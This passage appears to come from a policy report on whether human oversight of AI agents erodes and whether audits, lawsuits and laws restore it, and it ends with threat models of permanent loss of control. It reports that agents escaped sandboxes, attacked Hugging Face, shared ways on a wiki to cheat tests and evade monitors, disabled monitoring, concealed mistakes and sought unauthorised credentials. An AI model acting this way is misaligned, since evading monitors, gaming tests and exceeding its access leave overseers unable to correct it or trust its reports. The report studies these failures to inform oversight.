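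A pilot of 22 audits would need two full-time auditors for about three months. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that it would take around 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting onboarding and setting up access. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, that is about $345,000, which a frontier company can easily afford. The company would be reluctant because of the delays that follow a failed audit, which could cost it far more.

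Nobody has tried the audits yet. If a pilot found no gaps, this could mean that the staff understood their work or that the auditors asked poor questions, and Bodkin and colleagues admit that the pilot couldn't show which. Few auditors have the right expertise, and they depend on the companies for access. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised access to outside evaluators, but those promises don't cover tests of what staff understand.

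Bodkin and colleagues also argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone proves that AI review is adequate. Human review doesn't meet that standard either, since the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. It would be fairer to give people and AI the same tests and use whichever does better at each job. Human understanding would still matter, because someone has to decide what the tests should contain and what to do about the results.

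### When does delegation keep people in control?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in a passage that jc-aiwiki quotes, argues that what matters is whether people can effectively monitor and intervene, not whether they approve every action. That is a sensible principle, but a company can too easily say that it meets it. More specific conditions would make the claim possible to check. People who delegate checking to AI keep control if:

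- they know roughly how much the checker misses, from tests on the kind of work it actually monitors, and somebody outside the company has repeated those tests;
- they know which activity the checker doesn't cover, and would soon find out if it stopped running;
- they regularly read work that it did not flag, and compare its verdicts with evidence that the agents didn't supply;
- a named person, or an automatic stop that people have set, can halt the work before the damage becomes hard to undo;
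- enough staff understand the work to overrule the checker, and could replace it or slow the agents down if they stopped trusting it.

Delegating the checking to an AI ends human control if people can learn about the agents only from that AI, or if they can no longer act when they disagree with it. People may still receive and sign a weekly report after they have lost control.

Anthropic met some of these conditions in August 2026. Its online monitor could block an action before it ran, and METR, an outside organization, had tested the monitoring. Coverage was poor, with gaps described in Anthropic's own risk report. There is hardly any public evidence on the last condition because, according to Bodkin and colleagues, no frontier company publishes measurements of how well its staff understand what their agents produce.

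They also quote a July 2026 guide to AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Cherny placed Anthropic at a step where people manage by exception, and said the company was pushing towards the next step, where Claude starts most of the agents itself. When people manage by exception, it becomes more important to read unflagged work, because the only exceptions that reach them are those an AI has recognised.

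## Do accidents, courts and laws restore checks fast enough?

The critics' best argument is that weak oversight eventually hurts somebody, and the harm then leads people to restore oversight. An accident may frighten a company into repairing its checks, customers may leave, a court may impose penalties, or legislators may write new rules. These responses work only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to a company and can make that company change. The harm must also leave people able to respond.

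### How long other industries took

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list industries in which companies raced to the bottom on safety until regulators intervened, including steamboats, meatpacking and aviation. They also discuss self-driving cars and the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. They don't say how long correction took, but the dates of some well-known events give a rough idea.

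| Industry | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | Commercial service began in 1807. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852. | 45 years |
| Aviation | The first powered flight was in 1903. Congress introduced federal licences for pilots and aircraft in 1926. | 23 years |
| Meatpacking | Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy meat plants in February 1906. Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act that June. | 4 months |
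| Stock trading | Share prices collapsed briefly on 6 May 2010, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators approved new circuit breakers on 10 June. | 5 weeks |
| Self-driving cars | A car run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. | 22 days |

The times in the first two rows run from the start of an industry and the others from a single event, so they aren't strictly comparable. But boiler explosions were obvious and easy to trace to a boat, and Congress still took 31 years to pass even a weak law. In the two fastest cases, regulators already had the power to intervene. The Securities and Exchange Commission could restrict trading without a new law, and California could suspend the permits Cruise needed to run driverless cars.

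Narayanan and Kapoor draw a somewhat different lesson from self-driving cars, where they find that commercial success has followed safety. Waymo expanded cautiously, had the best safety results and pulled ahead. Cruise and Uber took more risks, and by 2025 Cruise was closing and Uber had sold its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think the link is causal, and describe the role of regulation as small but helpful. Yet they also say that Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence, so its commercial failure may have depended largely on a regulator acting first. Their sample is only four companies, and when they wrote, it was too early to tell whether the aggressive approach of the fourth, Tesla, would hurt its business.

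Correction can also be partial. The 1906 law protected people who ate the meat but did nothing for the workers who packed it, whose safety is also on Narayanan and Kapoor's list. Sometimes correction goes too far. Narayanan and Kapoor mention nuclear power, which a public backlash probably held back in many countries.

OpenAI didn't need a permit to run the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, so no regulator could have stopped the tests by withdrawing one. In this respect, AI research is more like early steamboats than self-driving cars.

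### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's response to the attack is good evidence for the critics. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). No court or law required either step. The attack also led Anthropic to search its own records for similar break-ins.

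But the first repairs were incomplete. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. This pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed them before resuming training.

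OpenAI expects to have to pause again as AI develops, the Los Angeles Times reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). This expectation is realistic, but it also suggests that a repair may last only until a more capable model finds another way out.

A company can cut off its models' internet access within hours, but it can't change what they have learned that quickly. OpenAI's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when their proper tools weren't working, Axios reports. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* therefore includes plans to change how the company trains and audits its models, as well as how it secures its network. OpenAI can test the new security by attacking it, but it will take longer to find out whether the changes to training have worked.

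Outsiders have confirmed only some of this. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

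### An incident that stayed quiet

Hugging Face could detect the attack on it and go public. A less dramatic case took longer to come out. For about two months, OpenAI's agents posted messages to each other on a little-used German programming wiki, sharing ways to cheat on tests and hide from human monitors. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, and an agent posted a workaround for the other agents.

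People outside OpenAI could see the problem, but OpenAI confirmed its role only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

OpenAI has since become more open. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing incidents, under which it will lean towards disclosure even when unsure how much an incident matters, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Scripps News reports that it also disclosed six earlier incidents, in which models had, among other things, concealed mistakes, invented a citation and looked for credentials they weren't authorised to have. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

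The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can narrow it without asking anyone. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned voluntary promises to pause if they approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI then paused twice anyway, so a company with a weak promise may still act after an accident, but the decision is entirely its own.

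### California goes to court

On 16 November, almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, California sued the company. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing, without proper safeguards and monitoring, models it knew to be dangerous. He calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If the state proves this, the case will provide some of the evidence missing so far that commercial pressure led a company to neglect a particular check. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

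Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Taking those profits could be a powerful remedy. In the earlier examples, a company skips a worthwhile check because it bears only a small share of the harm. It would have much less reason to skip the check if it stood to lose the profits from doing so, even if the victims' losses were small.

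The lawsuit also supports the critics' more general point that old institutions can deal with new technology. Bonta is relying on consumer protection and public nuisance law, which both predate AI agents. But legal action is slow. The state took about two months to open a formal investigation and another two to sue, and a judgment could be years away. By then OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved several times.

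Lawsuits can also discourage the openness they depend on. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's publications against it, including an October report that agents the company was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other companies may decide it is safer to publish less. Courts can counter this by punishing concealment more severely than the incidents. Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack* reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

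Fifteen other states, in a coalition led by the Iowa Attorney General, tried a quicker route by writing to OpenAI. They asked it to stop the tests that had led to the attack until it showed it could run them in a controlled way. Unlike California, which could order Cruise off the road, these states could only make a request.

### Which laws reach internal use?

| Law | Applies from | What it requires | Internal use |
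|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. | The framework has to cover it. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months. |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, but developers report incidents within 72 hours. | Nearly identical to California's |
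| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly outside audit | Auditors check whether a company follows its own safety plan. |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. | Disputed, because the duty may begin only once a model is on the market |

California's reporting duty depends on what counts as a critical safety incident. California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four kinds:

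- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

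The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the fourth kind comes close to covering it. The law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit deception. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The attack probably still falls outside the law, because the agents seldom tried to deceive people.

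Legislators had considered a stronger law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and exempted assessments of internal use from public disclosure. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so a single maximum fine would cost it less than 0.2% of that revenue.

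New York's law also became narrower. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill would impose broad duties without being specific enough, and the amended version follows California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's attorney general can enforce the law, but private parties cannot sue under it, according to IRMI.

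These compromises may have been necessary, because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding California bill in 2024, and a narrow law is better than none. At least one AI company, Anthropic, supported SB 53. But opponents weakened the law before any serious accident had tested it. If they can do the same after an accident, accidents will not reliably restore strong oversight.

The laws have had some effect. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The company also reported the wiki incident to the European Commission. The Commission confirmed that it received the report but would not say when. Congressman Pat Ryan says OpenAI refused to answer when he and a colleague asked about incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack.

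Europe's rules also have gaps. The code allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit either category, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. And the reports go to the authorities, not the public, so customers and journalists can't act on them.

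### Washington and self-policing

The federal government could close these gaps, but it has mostly resisted new rules. In late September 2026, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Infocom reports that he also told the United Nations that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) interprets the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House as a sign that there will be no regulation for now.

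An executive order in June had called for another voluntary framework, under which companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, this works like a licensing system in practice, because the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models until July. So the government can act quickly when it wants to, but a framework tied to a model's release does little about internal use before then.

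Congress has also considered overriding state laws on AI risks. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general, including California's Bonta, opposed a provision in a defence bill that would have done so (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Companies would find a single national standard easier to follow than several state laws. But if it replaced those laws with weaker duties, it would remove some of the few legal checks on internal use.

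The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the whole industry, and California Governor Gavin Newsom has told state agencies to draft stronger safety recommendations. Both actions followed the summer's incidents, as the critics would expect, but neither has yet produced a binding requirement.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, which could provide a check on activities the laws barely cover. Apollo Research explains that an independent reviewer of training runs can read a company's confidential records and publish only the conclusion. This gives the public more reason to believe the company's claims without revealing its secrets to rivals.

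The companies and evaluators then had to agree on who controls what the evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. Anthropic says this doesn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it wants only to redact confidential information. Both companies have real secrets to protect, but information about how a company trains a model can be a trade secret and also the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

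Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. An evaluator that hopes to keep a large client has a reason to assess it leniently. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

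OpenAI chose four specialist organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) and signed agreements with them on 16 November, the day California sued. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside the company investigating whether training encouraged models to undermine oversight, whether models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions limit its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

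Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them, and employees who fear for their jobs will tell them less. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account.

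Even with full access, evaluators can't promise much. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested. But evaluators can discover that a monitor isn't running or that staff have ignored a warning, the failures that mattered most at OpenAI in July.

Within four months of the attack, OpenAI had agreed to let several credible outsiders examine its internal use of AI, though no US law required it to. That is quick by the standards of other industries. But Apollo's first assignment will end by the spring of 2027, when public attention to the attack may have faded, and OpenAI can decide whether to extend it.

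### What if repair needs oversight too?

A small model can show what happens when companies lose checks at one rate and someone restores them at another. The model is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

Let *h* be the share of important decisions that have a working human check. In each period, companies lose a share *e* of the checks they have, and somebody rebuilds a share *r* of the missing ones. The share stops changing when the losses equal the repairs:

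*e* × *h* = *r* × (1 − *h*)

*h* = *r* / (*r* + *e*)

If checks are restored at a rate *r* of 0.3 and removed at a rate *e* of 0.1, the share of decisions with a working check, *h*, settles at 75%. If faster automation raises *e* to 0.4, *h* settles at 43%, so oversight is much weaker but doesn't disappear. The premise that repairing a check takes longer than removing it means that *r* is smaller than *e*, so *h* settles below 50%.

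This version assumes that the repair rate is constant, but it might fall as oversight weakens. The people who still check the work are often the ones who notice that a check is missing, know how to rebuild it and can give evidence to a court. If the repair rate is instead 0.3*h*, *h* settles at 1 − *e*/0.3, or at zero if *e* is 0.3 or more.

Harm could also have the opposite effect. When more checks are missing, there may be more accidents, which may lead managers, courts and legislators to rebuild checks faster. A repair rate of 0.6 × (1 − *h*) represents this possibility. The table shows where *h* settles in each version.

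| Share of checks lost per period (*e*) | Repair rate stays the same | Repair slows as oversight weakens | Repair speeds up as oversight weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 33% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 43% | 0% | 45% |

When companies lose checks slowly, the last two columns are the same, so an observer who found working checks on two thirds of a company's important decisions couldn't tell which version applied. The difference would appear only when the company started to lose checks faster.

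Recovery would also be slower if the repair rate depended on *h*. Suppose *h* has fallen to 1% and *e* then drops back to 0.1. With a constant repair rate of 0.3, it takes two periods for a third of the decisions to have a working check again. With a rate of 0.3*h*, it takes 23, because almost nobody is left to start the repairs.

Both sides can accept that competition and automation remove checks and will remove them faster in future. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds only if the rate at which checks are restored stays steady or rises as oversight weakens. The reply's more alarming conclusion, that oversight could collapse, holds only if that rate falls as oversight weakens and companies lose checks faster than anyone can rebuild them.

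How fast checks are restored may depend on the kind of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic sped up repairs after the break-in at Hugging Face, which was public and had an obvious victim. Nobody outside a company would report a subtle flaw in its AI-written research, so finding the flaw depends on the people whose checks may be disappearing.

Nobody has measured *e* or *r* for any AI company, or how *r* changes as oversight weakens. The events of 2026 provide a few repair times, but all come from failures that somebody noticed. To estimate the rates, a company would have to record when each check lapses and when it starts working again, including checks whose lapse never causes an incident.

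## Would weaker oversight lead to a lasting loss of control?

Weak oversight leads to catastrophe only if something goes wrong that the lost checks would have caught. For the catastrophe to be lasting, something must also prevent people from recovering afterwards.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that oversight erodes badly, a 20% chance that something dangerous then gets through, and a 25% chance that people never recover from it. These invented numbers give a 3% chance of a lasting loss of control. Certainty that oversight will erode would raise that only to 5%. The last two steps therefore matter a great deal, and the evidence about code review and racing is little help in estimating them.

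*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a loss of control as existential only if people permanently lose the means of revising the arrangements that govern AI. Dependence on AI or a temporary interruption of control isn't enough. People can have meaningful influence without supervising every action or understanding every component, but they need a practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise those arrangements.

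There are at least three ways in which weaker oversight might contribute to a permanent loss:

| What happens | What else has to be true | Why people might not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI goes uncorrected | A system has aims that nobody intended, avoids correction and is capable enough to succeed | It hides, spreads beyond its developer's reach or passes its aims to its successors |
| Institutions stop needing people | AI can do nearly all work, and competition rewards whoever replaces people with it | People have lost the income and political weight they would need to change course |
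| A few people direct the AI workforce | AI reliably obeys them, and no rival or institution can stop them | Nobody whose cooperation they need is left to refuse |

### Misaligned AI goes uncorrected

Oversight matters most directly here because reviewers and monitors might discover a model's unintended goal before the model does much damage. If the model also helps train its successor, the goal could persist after the model is retired.

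The argument for a lasting loss of control requires more than a faulty goal, since a model that merely favors long answers is not a threat. *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* includes the premise of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue similar means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. A system would also have to be able to withstand people's attempts to stop it.

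AI agents can cause trouble without being able to make it permanent. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could still stop its agents once it understood what they were doing. This fits METR's earlier judgement that agents inside the leading companies couldn't make an unauthorised operation highly robust. Models have improved a lot since that judgement, so this is weak reassurance about later systems.

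The controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might also stop such a system, but a company whose oversight has eroded may no longer have them in working order.

### Institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently even if no AI system tries to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, according to the paper, both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. The paper suggests that the influence people get from being needed is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

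Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century. If AI does the work, that money no longer goes to workers by default.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so they have a reason to educate citizens and listen to them. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens.

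Culture has a similar limit, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. But an ideology that AI systems produce and spread could outlast its human believers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another can simply shift the burden. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

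Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, even better than today, but have little say over society's direction. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, since people could no longer direct resources towards ends they chose.

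None of this requires a failure of oversight at an AI company. Every system could do what its user asked and pass every audit. Like the reply, the argument describes many decisions that each seem sensible but together remove people from the process. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, even perfect monitoring at AI companies wouldn't be enough to prevent a lasting loss of control.

Their proposals include taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and better democratic processes. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more valuable the work a rule prevents, the more people gain by getting round it. They think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

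### RAND's model of who decides

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make this kind of loss measurable. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. The basic unit of their model is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle a choice if its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

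A committee of five people that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, one for each possible group of three. It can illustrate the three ways in which Moon and Boudreaux think AI reduces human agency:

- **Human disenfranchisement.** AI takes over the work of two members and their seats disappear. Two people can now decide for everyone.
- **AI enfranchisement.** All five people stay, but four AI systems also get a vote. A majority now takes five votes out of nine, and only one of the 126 minimal coalitions consists entirely of people. If the four systems always vote together, they need to persuade just one person, while people who oppose them have to be unanimous.
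- **AI agenda control.** The five people keep all the votes, but an AI reduces 20 options to two before they meet.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people wouldn't know which options the AI had excluded.

The model has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux treat this as the point of irreversibility and suggest monitoring how far away it is. The definition covers only the structure of power, not who holds it or when, or whether, society will reach that state. A human dictator would fit the definition, and a group of AI systems could too. A committee that decides everything unanimously would also fit, because its only minimal coalition is the whole committee. The size and membership of the coalition therefore matter as much as the fact that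 there is only one.

Boudreaux argues that people couldn't leave the end state because the AI systems might not agree to return power, people might have lost the skills to take over, and AI would be so deeply embedded in institutions that removing it would be costly and complex. This argument depends on further assumptions about AI and institutions. An aligned system might return power when asked, and a costly removal is still possible. The loss of skill could be harder to reverse if it affected a whole society. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents an economic model in which AI advice can weaken people's incentive to learn until their shared knowledge collapses. In the model, this happens only if the advice is accurate enough and people readily put in less effort.

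Working out who is really decisive is also difficult. A person who approves whatever an AI recommends still counts as a member of the coalition, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Boudreaux suggests also tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks an AI handles. But people may override AI less often because it has improved, so the override rate is ambiguous too.

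Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, which avoids some of these problems. A company could test this by running an important process without AI for a week. The company would learn more about its ability to recover than it would from counting human votes.

### Would aligned AI protect people?

If AI systems did what people wanted, people could ask them for help in keeping control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes by a critic of Kulveit and colleagues, develops this objection. The critic asks how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies could lose power if they had truthful, superhuman advisers. The advisers would warn them, and only a few dozen people would have to agree on a response. The critic guesses that a world where AI is aligned but everyone loses power is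 about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

The critic also objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss, because people can be selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might serve their interests better than they would themselves. This is a fair point about individual decisions. But people keep control only if they can take back the power to decide, and an AI that made excellent decisions could still make itself impossible to replace.

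Kulveit and colleagues reply that a society can drift away from human interests even while each AI follows its instructions. An aligned AI adviser might correctly tell a company that it will go bankrupt unless it replaces its staff, and give every competitor the same advice. Better advisers could help the companies negotiate a joint limit, but also help each one get around it.

People may also not want good advice. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies people's preferences can't supply wisdom they lack. If someone prefers not to question a cherished belief, an obedient AI won't challenge it. Developers could instead build AI that favours what people would want after careful thought, but that AI would be steering its users, and developers would have to get its judgement right.

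The critic's notes include a version of the argument that does not assume perfect alignment. About 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers, who prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. Some people insist on truthful AI, but they become a shrinking minority. The critic finds this version more convincing than expected, though it requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for years, and millions of AI researchers might fix the faults in that time. If those researchers deliberately sabotaged the work instead, the danger would again be misaligned AI that seeks power.

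These dangers can also reinforce each other. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author writes in the same online discussion that such disempowerment matters partly because it makes an AI takeover more likely. A society that has handed most of its work to AI would have fewer ways to resist a system that turned against it.

### What if people still own everything?

Even if nobody earned a wage, somebody would own the companies, land and computers. The critic argues that income would therefore go to human owners, whose AI could invest it for them. If AI systems could earn wages, the supply of AI workers could grow so fast that their wages fell to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

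Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough. They cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its early advantage. They also cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who consider the possibility that people become too weak to defend their property rights. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so their history is better evidence that ownership can pass from one group to another than that all people could lose it.

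Much depends on whether keeping people in charge means giving something up once or every year. A participant in the discussion cites an argument by Christiano in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and uses all of them to influence the future. People control the other 99% but use only a tenth of it for that purpose. The AI might end up with about 10% of the influence, which is bad for people but far from a total loss.

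A cost that recurs every year is more dangerous than a one-time cost. Suppose businesses under human supervision start with 99% of the economy and grow by 5% a year, while unsupervised ones start with 1% and grow by 10%. The unsupervised businesses would overtake the others after about 99 years. If AI raised the growth rates to 30% and 50%, they would overtake them after about 32 years. These rates are invented, and laws or taxes could change the actual ones.

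The critic answers that owners don't need to slow their AI down, because they can let it make money without supervision and decide later how to spend the profits. That works only if the AI acts for them, and an owner who has stopped checking may not know whether it does. Eroded oversight therefore weakens this answer, even though *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't depend on oversight failing inside AI companies.

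### Control in a few hands

Most people own little capital, so they have little reason to be reassured by an argument that owners will keep their power. The critic accepts this and expects strong pressure towards concentrated power, as do several people in the online discussion. One of them asks why politicians wouldn't win elections by campaigning against a system that starved everyone, and challenges Kulveit and colleagues to describe a plausible way for AI, rather than shareholders or dictators, to end up in charge.

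Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Even a dictator needs police who will arrest protesters, and a chief executive needs engineers who will build the product. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders wear the state "like an exoskeleton" and bypass human checks and balances.

The same could happen inside an AI company. OpenAI staff had known for weeks about their agents' posts on a German wiki, and the public learned this because employees talked to Reuters. If AI agents did those employees' work, fewer people would know about such an incident and be able to report it. Even if a company replaced staff only to save money, its later leaders could take advantage of the staff's absence.

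The danger here is AI that is too obedient to the wrong leaders, so better alignment could increase this risk while reducing the risk of misaligned AI. The leaders would also need to get far enough ahead that other companies, governments and courts couldn't stop them. The loss of control could become permanent if automated surveillance and weapons made revolt hopeless, and if AI officials kept enforcing the same rules after the leaders died.

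In this case a few people could still stop the AI, so humans wouldn't have lost control in the strict sense, although nearly everyone else would have. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* distinguishes this from a case where everybody loses power at once, such as when countries are stuck in an arms race that none of them wants. Commenters on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* disagree about whether rule by a single billionaire would count as existential. One argues that humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled even if the billionaire killed almost everyone else, while another calls the result a terrible impoverishment of human diversity and values.

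AI could also make power harder to concentrate. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that if democracies support open and decentralised access to advanced models, AI agents could help citizens detect manipulation and organise against governments or companies that overreach. Citizens would need their own capable agents before leaders stopped needing the public's cooperation.

### Would people let it happen?

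Narayanan and Kapoor take harms such as inequality, concentrated power and democratic backsliding seriously, but think these are unlikely to be existential. Societies have recovered from severe harm before. A slow decline also gives people time to understand the problem and respond, perhaps with the help of AI.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) gives sociological reasons to expect such a response. Jedlička argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as people protesting, forming unions and voting for politicians who promise to protect them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Many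 of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls its economy. For the loss to be global, people would have to lose influence under all these systems, or one country would have to dominate the others.

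Resistance isn't certain to succeed, judging by history. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact often didn't last, and expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with advanced AI might predict and suppress unrest before it could have any influence. They also think countries that hold back from AI could lose power to those that don't.

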